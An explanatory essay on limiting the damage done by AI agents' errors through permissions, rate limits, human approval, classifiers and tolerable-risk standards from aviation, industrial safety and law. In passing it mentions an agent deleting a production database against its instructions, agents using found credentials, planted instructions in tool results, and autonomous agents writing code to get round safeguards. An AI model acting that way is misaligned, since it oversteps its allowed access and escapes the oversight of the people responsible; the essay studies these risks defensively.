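Testing can seldom show, by the time a company wants to use an agent, that the agent's most damaging errors are rare enough. The company can still use the agent if it limits the damage an error can do or has a person approve certain actions first. Limits work even if nobody notices the error. Approval can be more selective, but it fails if the agent doesn't request it or the person doesn't notice the error.

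### What each limit stops

Permissions determine which tools an agent can call and which records it can reach. Suppose 40% of the support agent's wrong deletions hit an account belonging to someone other than the customer who wrote in. For each request, a program outside the model could issue a key that opens only the logged-in customer's accounts. Those errors would then be impossible, and wrong deletions would fall from 73 a year to about 44. The key would not prevent the remaining errors, which involve the right customer. For example, she may have wanted to close only one of her two accounts.

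A rate limit slows an agent down. A limit of 30 account deletions an hour would hardly affect ordinary work, but it would prevent an agent stuck in a loop from deleting 10,000 accounts in a few minutes. If each deletion cost $5,000 and someone noticed the problem within the hour, the loss would be at most $150,000 instead of $50 million.

| Control | Errors it stops | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
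| No access to a tool | Every error with that tool | Errors with the remaining tools |
| Access to one customer's records only | Actions on another customer's records | Wrong actions on the right customer's records |
| Cap on each payment | A single large overpayment | Repeated small ones, and the right amount sent to the wrong person |
| Cap on the daily total | Losses above the cap | Any loss below it |
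| Rate limit | Fast repetition | Errors at normal speed |
| Approval | Errors that the approver recognises | Errors that look correct, and actions the agent doesn't ask about |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, combines several of these controls for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the most it may transfer in total, which is base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The same hardware holds the salary figures and bank details, so the agent never receives them and can't leak them. Even with these controls, if the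 payroll were $500,000 and the margin 5%, the agent could overpay by $25,000 every month without exceeding the cap.

A limit written into an agent's instructions is weaker than one that another program enforces. PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands, but its token let it delete the database anyway. IMDA recommends making a forbidden tool impossible to call, instead of telling the agent not to use it.

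An agent's permissions also need to fit the person making the request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not one of the IT staff with that privilege. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy". One remedy is to check permissions at every call, because a decision made at start-up may no longer hold.

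Every restriction also stops the system from doing some useful work. A support agent that can't delete accounts makes no wrong deletions, but someone else has to handle 200 deletion requests a day.

### What official guidance asks for

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, reports that it released the guidance containing the firewall example on 1 May, jointly with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity bodies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

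| | Singapore's framework | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Those where the organisation finds the remaining risk tolerable | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only |
| Actions that need approval | High-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user adds | High-impact actions and those where an error is costly |
| Examples | Editing sensitive data, permanent deletion, sending communications, making payments | System resets, sending data out of the network, deleting critical records or logs |
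| Who decides when to ask | The organisation, with room for users to set stricter limits | The system's designers or operators, never the agent |
| Checks on the approvers | Override rates, response times and training | Clear responsibility for errors, and tests of whether agents can get round human review |

Neither document sets a maximum error rate in its advice on risk and approval. IMDA says that some risk will always remain and leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't say how unlikely an error has to be before an agent may act alone. A single number could hardly fit both a mislabelled ticket and a lost database, but without one, two companies can follow the same guidance and accept very different amounts of harm.

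The lists of examples can also lead a company to require approval too often. Suppose the support agent sends one email for each of its 1,000 daily requests. Singapore's framework gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action, so a company that took the example literally would have a person approve every email. At $2 a review, this would cost $2,000 a day. If a typical wrong email costs $5 and one in 1,000 is wrong, wrong emails would cost an expected $5 a day. Reviewing emails would also leave less time for the deletions. A reviewer with an eight-hour day and 1,200 actions to review has 24 seconds for each, compared with 2.4 minutes if she reviews only the 200 deletions. The framework offers its examples as possibilities, so a company can consider severity as well as reversibility when choosing which actions need approval.

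The joint guidance is stricter about which tasks to give an agent at all. Permanently deleting customers' accounts is probably not a low-risk task, so a company that followed the guidance closely would not let the support agent do it. It seems odd, then, that the same document describes approval for deleting critical records. The approval step may be a barrier in case an agent approved for simple tasks drifts into riskier ones, which the guidance warns about elsewhere. The restriction may also be meant to loosen. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described lower-risk uses as the place to begin "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". After an incident with an agent, however, its August advice to individuals was again to keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and have a person review and approve what the agent does.

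### Sorting actions by risk

Dayos, a Singapore company that builds software for automating office work, sorts its own IT requests before its agent handles any. In IMDA's case study, the company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent resolves these with the employee who asked, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software.

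This division is sensible, and it takes little effort to apply because it covers types of request, not individual actions. But it depends on classifying each type correctly. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. An administrator can reset a password again, but if the agent gave the first one to an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the requester to confirm wouldn't help, since the requester is the impostor. A check every two weeks would probably come too late.

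Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has more detailed default permissions. It can read files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command, an instruction typed to the operating system, can last for the whole project. Lasting approvals reduce repeated questions, but they also cover situations the user didn't foresee. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for example because it also writes an unexpected file.

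A more formal approach is to give each action a score. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, describe a system that uses a language model to rate an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk, such as privacy, fairness and accountability. The ratings can differ by context, so the system first averages them within each dimension. It then combines the dimensions:

score = 100 × Σ(weight × average rating)/Σ(weight)

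The result is a sum over the dimensions and lies between 0 and 100. With the example cut-offs, the system approves an action automatically below 30, applies a safeguard between 30 and 60, and refers anything above 60 to a person. It can also ask a person for help when the context is ambiguous, and it stores past ratings to reuse for similar actions. Reuse saves computation, but a stored rating can become wrong, for example if the provider stops keeping backups.

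The cut-offs have no evident justification. Satta Chiris and Mishra introduce them as "a sample threshold" and don't derive them from the cost of an error, the cost of a review or any record of past mistakes. A score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of harm, so an operator can't compare it with the thresholds for acting, asking or stopping.

Averaging can also hide a serious risk. In one example, Satta Chiris and Mishra give half the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to those specific to the field, and 10% to risks specific to the action. Suppose a permanent deletion is rated 0.2 on the first two groups and the maximum of 1 on the third, because nobody can undo it. Its score is 100 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 28, so the system would approve it automatically. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, which would be 48 out of 100 here, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend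 a targeted review when the score is low but the risk is concentrated in one place. But their sample cut-offs use only the score, so an operator who copied them would not catch this case. It would be safer to send every permanent deletion to a person whatever its score, or to set the cut-off from labelled past cases.

### Whether the agent asks

Some of the most detailed published figures on approval come from an early product. Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, used a web browser on a person's behalf to order groceries, make bookings and manage email. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks that resembled what it expected users to request. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

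- The agent sent an email to the wrong person.
- On two occasions, it removed labels from many emails at once.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

Five serious errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. These figures also describe a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so they are mainly useful for showing how a developer can measure errors and approval.

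OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before finishing an action that has outside effects, such as sending an email. On 607 test tasks in 20 categories, average recall (the share of cases where the model asked when it should have) was 92%. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model with one based on o3 (OpenAI, 2025). The new version asked before every financial transaction in the test. Its average recall was 94%, but on 607 tasks the increase could be due to chance.

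Recall measures whether the agent asked, and says nothing about whether the user noticed a mistake once it did. The share of errors that confirmation stops is

share stopped = recall × share that the user notices

if the agent is as likely to ask about wrong actions as about right ones. With 92% recall, confirmation stops 83% of errors if the user notices nine in ten, but only 46% if she notices half. Raising recall to 94% would bring that 46% up to just 47%. An inattentive user is therefore a much larger problem than the last few missed questions.

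OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. Its system card reports that the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. Users would therefore have had to catch about 98% of the errors put to them, unless the model asked more reliably about the riskiest ones. The estimate seems optimistic because the card does not report how often users caught errors.

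The content of an approval request also matters. In one of the card's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all emails with a certain label. Operator replies that it has selected those emails and is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed. The message would be the same if it had selected the wrong emails, and the user would find out only by looking at the screen. A question like "Delete 4,312 emails, including 17 from your bank?" would give the user details to check.

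Recall also ignores needless questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its user would soon stop reading.

Operator had other safeguards for tasks where OpenAI thought confirmation was not enough. The model was trained to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and on an artificial test set it declined 94% of the tasks it should have. On some websites, such as email services, it paused when the user stopped watching. Trained refusal is useful, but it is less reliable than a permission limit, because an agent with no access to a bank account cannot make a transfer.

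### What a million tool calls suggest

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give agents. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that other developers build on its models. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

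The irreversible share, 0.8%, is close to the support agent's 1%. Selective approval is attractive because a company that could identify these calls would have to review only about 8,000 of the million. But if people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in others, about 2,200 irreversible calls in the sample showed no sign of human involvement. The true number could be very different, because developers may supervise their riskiest actions more closely.

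A person can be involved without having approved the action. For example, she may have started the task and read the result an hour later. The study describes how people supervise agents but doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

Another limitation is that Claude itself classified the calls. It usually had no information about whether the company kept a backup of a deleted file, and it had none about approvals given in another program. Classification mistakes matter most for rare categories. If Claude recognises 90% of irreversible calls but wrongly labels 0.5% of reversible ones as irreversible, a measured share of 0.8% means a true share of only about 0.3%. If it instead misses half of the irreversible calls and mislabels no reversible ones, the true share is 1.6%. The sample also comes from one company's customers, whose agents may do different work from other agents.

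The study also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

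Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust. It adds that Claude Code requires manual approval of every action by default, so part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Those who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product earlier.

For some actions, watching the agent can replace approval. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file, for example, can stop it and restore the old version. But PocketOS's agent did its damage with a single command, so no one could have interrupted it in time. It therefore makes sense to keep the approval step for a few irreversible actions, even for experienced users.

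### Approval without attention

People who approve many correct requests in a row tend to stop examining them. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. It also warns of alert fatigue from too many requests. Knight Capital's staff generally did not read the warning emails they received.

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber. This rate alone can't show whether they approved requests without thinking. Careful users would approve 93% if that share of the requests were fine, but users who refused requests for reasons unrelated to their content might have the same approval rate.

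IMDA suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. Both measures are easy to track, but a good agent would also produce a low rejection rate. The support agent makes 6,000 deletions in a 30-day month, about six of them wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject six on average, and a reviewer who caught only half would reject three. In about one month in seven, the perfect reviewer would have three or fewer to reject, so a single month can't distinguish the two. Real reviewers also reject some correct deletions. At the 2% rate assumed earlier, that adds about 120 rejections a month, which hides the difference. Response times have a similar weakness, because a quick response may mean the case was easy.

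The company can test the reviewer directly by planting requests it knows are wrong. Suppose it adds five false deletion requests a day for 20 days, with a program that blocks them even if she approves them. If she catches 90 of the 100, her true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. Reviewing the planted requests costs $10 a day, but they may also help her stay alert, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear, a known problem in airport baggage screening. The planted requests raise the share of deletion requests that are wrong from one in 1,000 to about one in 40. The test will overstate her catch rate if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

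Reviewing all 200 deletions costs $400 a day, which isn't worthwhile if the reviewer is too inattentive. If she catches only 30% of the errors, the reviews prevent $300 of losses a day and the company loses $100. The reviews break even at a catch rate of 40%. Below that, the company would do better to spend the money on a longer recovery window. An approval step that nobody takes seriously may also do less visible harm if managers give the agent more authority because they believe a person is checking it.

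Several practices make review easier. IMDA recommends short requests that state the risk, and a written reason for decisions about high-risk actions. CodeBuddy translates complicated commands into plain language, including their side effects. This helps users who can't read the commands, but they then rely on the explanation being right. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lets programmers run some commands in an isolated environment (a sandbox) without asking each time. The sandbox limits the damage, so people have fewer requests to read.

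Developers also use software to decide which actions a person needs to see. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a classifier that checks actions not already covered by a list of permitted commands or a sandbox. It blocks around 4% of the actions it checks and sends an explanation back to the agent, which can often find a safer way. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. These are Cursor's own figures, and they don't measure how many harmful actions get through.

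Anthropic has built a similar classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's comments or the results of its tools. One risk it addresses is an overeager agent that uses a credential it found or deletes something in its way, much as PocketOS's agent did. Withholding the comments should keep the agent from swaying the classifier with a plausible excuse. But the classifier can't detect an error that only a tool's result would reveal, such as a record showing that the "inactive" customer logged in yesterday. A separate program screens those results for planted instructions, not for errors of this kind.

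### When a second check adds something

Human approval is more useful when the approver makes different mistakes from the agent. Radpour's argument for judging people and AI systems together is based on this, and it is a fair reply to those who regard approval as a formality. An approver need not be more accurate than the agent, but she is useful only if she catches some of the errors it misses.

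That is easier if she has information the agent lacks. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose practice IMDA describes, trains recruiters to look out for cases its agents tend to misjudge, such as unusual career paths. A reviewer could also decide what she would do before she sees the agent's recommendation, which takes longer but makes it harder to simply agree.

When an agent is about to delete a customer's account, the best person to approve the deletion may be the customer, because only she knows whether she wants the account closed. The system can email the account's registered address and ask her to confirm. If the agent has picked the wrong account, the email goes to that account's real owner, who can refuse. The check fails if a thief controls the mailbox or if customers click "confirm" without reading.

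Adding agents as approvers is less promising when they run on the same model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. An operator should measure how often copies of one model fail together before counting them as separate checks.

People can share an agent's mistakes too. If the company's written policy wrongly defines which accounts count as abandoned, the agent will propose 200 wrong deletions, and a careful reviewer working from the same policy will approve them all. A 30-day recovery window would still help. A cap of 50 deletions a day, reviewed or not, would limit the first day's damage to a quarter of those accounts, but it would leave 150 customers waiting on ordinary days.

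## How a tolerable error rate is chosen

Limits, recovery windows and approval make an agent's harmful errors rarer, but somebody still has to decide when they are rare enough. Safety engineers call a risk tolerable when those responsible accept it in return for a benefit, under stated conditions. This use of the word is fairly recent. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the planned British nuclear power station Sizewell B, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE described this attitude to industrial risk as new. Layfield also thought that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk.

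There are four main ways to decide how much error is tolerable. A regulator or standards body can set a limit. The operator can compare the agent with a competent person. The law can make whoever causes harm pay for it, and leave them to decide how much error to accept. Or society can decide that certain actions are unacceptable at any error rate.

### A fixed number

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each system a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how rarely it fails dangerously. To find the required level, an engineer estimates how often accidents would happen without the system and compares that with a tolerable rate. If the estimate is 500 times the tolerable rate, the system may fail to prevent at most one accident in 500. Each tenfold increase in that ratio raises the required SIL by one.

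| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

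The middle column is for equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong, such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency. If a plant needs the valve once every ten years and the valve fails one time in 1,000, it fails to stop an accident about once every 10,000 years. The last column is for equipment that runs continuously.

Confusing the two can make a poor system look good. Each of the support agent's deletions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, which looks like the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. But the agent makes 200 deletions a day, so it gets one wrong about every 120 hours. The lowest level for continuous use allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the agent fails more than 800 times as often.

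In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on how severe the failure is. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a failure that may injure passengers should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a failure that may kill a few people, and once in a billion hours for one that would kill several, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

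According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours for each failure that could cause a fatal accident was derived from the accident record. Faults in aircraft systems seemed to cause about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours. The goal became fewer than one in 10 million. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. The figure therefore combines the safety record of the time, a decision to do about four times better, and a round-number guess at how many failures could cause a fatal accident.

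Even so, a fixed number has advantages. Someone other than the operator usually sets it, it applies equally to competitors, and it doesn't loosen when a deadline approaches. Using one assumes that people can agree on what counts as a failure and can show how often it happens. The second assumption is weaker, because a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take centuries to confirm by testing.

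When approving aircraft designs, the FAA treats its figures for tolerable failure rates as a supplement to engineering judgement, and meeting them is not necessarily enough for approval. Designers must also assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. When software is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process instead, which must be stricter when a failure would do more harm.

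That last answer is hard to transfer to language models. An aircraft engineer can check code against written requirements, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, and no line of code decides which account it deletes. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) propose working towards graded certification for agents, like that in aviation and car-making. They also found that power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks all lack a standard way to evaluate whether agents deserve trust. Until there is one, a safety level for agents would have little evidence to support it.

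### Limits on the risk of death

British regulators put more weight on a duty to keep reducing risk than on numerical limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. For workers, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's wider interest, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. Risks between the upper and lower limits are tolerable only if those responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

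HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, even construction workers had a yearly risk of about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit. Public concern often matters more than the limits. Gas in the home killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, below the broadly acceptable line, but HSE still took enforcement action where appropriate because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

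A limit on each person's risk can also permit a lot of harm in total. If delivery robots exposed each of a city's 500,000 residents to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed each year, they would kill about 50 people a year. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people should not be expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE derived this criterion from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable, and warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards.

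The duty to reduce risk further comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer has to adopt a safety measure, even if its cost exceeds its benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer would not have to spend £1 million to spare five people bruised knees, but would have to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

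The duty covers health and safety, not lost accounts, but applying its test to the support agent shows how much difference the test can make. With a 30-day recovery window, wrong deletions cost an average of $60 a day. Also having a person approve every deletion would prevent about $54 of that, but would cost $400 a day. On an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the approver should be dropped. Under the stricter test, a cost 7.5 times the benefit might not be grossly disproportionate. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for sites with dangerous chemicals, mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times, with lower multiples for smaller risks.

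This approach still works when nobody knows the failure rate, because an inspector can ask what else the operator could have done and why it didn't. Inspectors usually start from established good practice. For AI agents, good practice is only a few years old and changes quickly, so two competent inspectors could easily disagree about what it includes. They could probably agree on the obvious cases, such as keeping backups out of the agent's reach.

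### As good as a competent person

Many people would accept an agent that makes no more mistakes than the person it replaces. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts this standard into law for self-driving vehicles by requiring the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The comparison is easy to understand, and it takes into account the harm of not using the machine, since people also crash. It requires knowing how often people make mistakes in the same conditions.

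The best evidence comes from the American robotaxi company Waymo (2026), which compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

*Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a difference of 45 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo against 48 expected for human drivers. With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, though even the low end is a large improvement. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, because at the national rate human drivers would have caused only two or three over that distance.

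The figures are Waymo's own. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but also that, according to analysts, the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo compares its cars with humans doing the same kind of driving, on surface streets, so the results don't show how the cars would perform on a snowy country road.

Waymo's margin over human drivers is wide, but it is harder to decide whether a car only slightly better than people would be good enough. Suppose road traffic kills 40,000 people a year, roughly the American figure in recent years. If cars that were 10% safer did all the driving, 4,000 fewer people would die each year. Waiting ten years for cars that were 90% safer would therefore mean up to 40,000 more deaths in the meantime. On this view, waiting for near-perfect cars does more harm than using imperfect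 ones.

One reply is that the average driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. If a fifth of drivers cause half of all crashes, the rest crash at 62.5% of the average rate. A car that crashed 10% less often than average would still crash 44% more often than they do. A careful driver who switched to it would be less safe, although the country as a whole might be safer. This is presumably why the British law refers to careful and competent drivers.

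A small advantage is also hard to prove. Over Waymo's mileage, cars 10% safer than human drivers would have had about 43 serious crashes instead of 48, a difference that chance could easily produce. The average also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the cars make. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco made an error that few human drivers would make, and every car with the same software could have repeated it. It therefore seems reasonable to require a clear safety margin over human drivers before a large release, while letting a small fleet operate and collect evidence.

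Office agents rarely have a human benchmark. Police and insurers record car crashes, but few companies know how often their clerks delete the wrong account. If the support agent's company found that its clerks were wrong once in 500 deletions, the agent's error rate would be half theirs. But agents are cheap, so a company may use them much more. If the agent handled three times as many deletions as the clerks did, it would wrongly delete 50% more accounts than they had.

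### Leaving it to whoever pays

If companies have to pay for the harm their AI agents cause, they can choose the error rate themselves and a regulator doesn't need to. The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic formula for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. An owner is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. A company that expects to pay for its agent's errors has a reason to make the same calculation in advance, and it knows more about its agent than a regulator does. It would keep adding safeguards until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented.

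If an insurer charges less to cover an AI agent with a tested recovery window, the company has a financial reason to build one even if no one requires it.

All this works only if victims notice the harm, can show who caused it, and can be adequately compensated with money. It also depends on clear rules about who pays, and the rules for AI agents are still unsettled. Legislation can fill some of these gaps. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets consumers claim for destroyed or corrupted data. Claimants still have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than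 people are entitled to expect, and the directive doesn't set an error rate above which a product counts as defective.

The main objection is that a company can't pay more than it has. For example, a firm worth $2 million might have an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm can lose only $2 million, so its own expected loss is $2,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $10,000 a year would cost far less than the expected harm it prevented, but more than the firm would expect to lose without it.

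Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers. The insurer then bears the loss up to the policy limit, so it has a reason to check the agent. But insurers depend on losses being unrelated. If 100 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, and their losses are unrelated, an insurer will pay an average of $1 million a year and rarely more than $4 million. If all 100 agents run on one model and fail after the same faulty update, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $100 million in a year when they fail. It may charge a high premium or exclude AI errors from the policy. Liability probably works best for errors that are common, visible and modest in cost, such as misdirected refunds. It works less well for rare disasters, because it leaves the choice of error rate to a firm that would go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

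### Actions with no acceptable rate

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building any fully autonomous agent, which it defines as a system that can write and run its own code beyond the constraints people set. This is the highest of the paper's five levels of AI system, ranked by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses a branch of the program. At the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop.

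Mitchell and colleagues examined products, research and marketing claims for benefits and risks under headings such as accuracy, privacy, security and safety. Some benefits, including efficiency and help for users, grew with autonomy. So did many risks, because small errors build up over several steps and people check less. At the highest level of autonomy, an agent that can write any program may also write one that gets round a safeguard. They found "no clear benefit" in going to this level, and many foreseeable harms. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

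In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. No error rate would have justified letting the computers respond to the alarm themselves.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy expect it to help explain human intelligence, make up for human error, or produce systems that could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even very advanced systems.

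Their review shows which risks tend to rise with autonomy, but it doesn't measure how much, so it can't show that the risks outweigh the benefits in a particular job. The boundary of the ban is also unclear, because their table and their written definition differ. The table describes the top level as a model that creates and runs new code, which ordinary coding agents do every day. The definition adds that the code must go beyond predefined constraints, which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sandbox. The support agent can only call the tools it has been given, so it is one level below the ban even if it deletes many accounts.

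A narrower rule would ban certain actions instead of a type of agent. A company might decide that no agent may ever erase its last backup. This makes sense when nothing could make up for the harm, nobody can verify the error rate, and a person has time to do the job. The ban then only takes up some of that person's time. When there is no time for a person to step in, as when a car has to brake, the ban would itself do harm. Aircraft engineers already combine absolute bans with limits on probability, since their rule that no single failure may be catastrophic applies however unlikely that failure is.

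### Dividing a target among safeguards

An engineer can work backwards from a target to find how often the agent itself may be wrong. Suppose the support agent's company will tolerate one unrecoverable deletion in ten years. The agent makes 730,000 deletions in that time, so the target is 1 in 730,000, or about 1.4 in a million.

The company has two safeguards. A person approves each deletion and catches 90% of the wrong ones. A 30-day recovery window then lets customers rescue 95% of the rest. If the two work independently, the share of the agent's errors that become permanent is

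0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

and the agent's own error rate can be as high as

(1/730,000)/0.005 = 2.7 in 10,000

The agent's actual error rate of 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000, is still too high. In ten years it would propose 730 wrong deletions, of which 73 would get past the approver and three or four would be permanent. The company can close the gap by cutting the agent's errors by almost three-quarters, raising the approver's catch rate from 90% to just over 97%, or raising the recovery rate from 95% to almost 99%.

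Whether the company should try to meet the target depends on how it chose the target. Meeting it would prevent about one permanent deletion every four years. At $5,000 per deletion, that would save about $1,300 a year, so a company that cared only about its losses would spend no more than that. A company that applied the test of gross disproportion might spend up to $13,000 a year. If the company's clerks used to permanently lose one account a year under the same safeguards, the agent would already be the better choice. A company that had ruled out permanent deletions by agents would not make this calculation.

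The target may also have to cover more than deletions. If the company will tolerate one irreversible error of any kind in ten years, and there are five kinds, each kind might get a fifth of that allowance. That allows one permanent deletion in 50 years, which lowers the agent's permitted error rate to about 5 in 100,000.

### Safeguards that fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the second safeguard does as well on the errors the first one missed as on errors in general, and often it doesn't. An approver is most likely to allow the deletion of a dormant account, because it looks unwanted, and the owner of such an account is also the least likely to notice the deletion. If customers rescue only 80% of the accounts the approver missed, 2% of the agent's errors become permanent instead of 0.5%. The company then loses about 15 accounts in ten years, and the agent's permitted error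 rate falls to 7 in 100,000.

Adding safeguards can help less than expected for the same reason. A key that opens only the logged-in customer's accounts would stop 40% of the agent's wrong deletions, and a check of the last login would stop 60%. If the two worked independently, they would together stop 76%, just enough to meet the target. But both mainly catch deletions of someone else's account. If the login check already catches everything the key would, the two together still stop only 60%, and the agent misses the target.

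Approval can fail completely as a safeguard if the agent and the approver follow the same mistaken policy. On a day when this happens, approval stops none of the 200 wrong deletions. Customers rescue 190 of the accounts, and the other ten are lost permanently. To keep to no more than one permanent loss in ten years, the company could have such a day only once a century. At one day in 1,000, the rate assumed in earlier examples, it would lose about 37 accounts in ten years.

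The FAA has a strict rule that several failures count as one unless designers can show they are independent. A company following this rule could not multiply the approver's 10% by the window's 5%, because it has not shown that the two miss different errors. If it counted only the window, the agent's permitted error rate would be 2.7 in 100,000, about 37 times lower than its actual rate.

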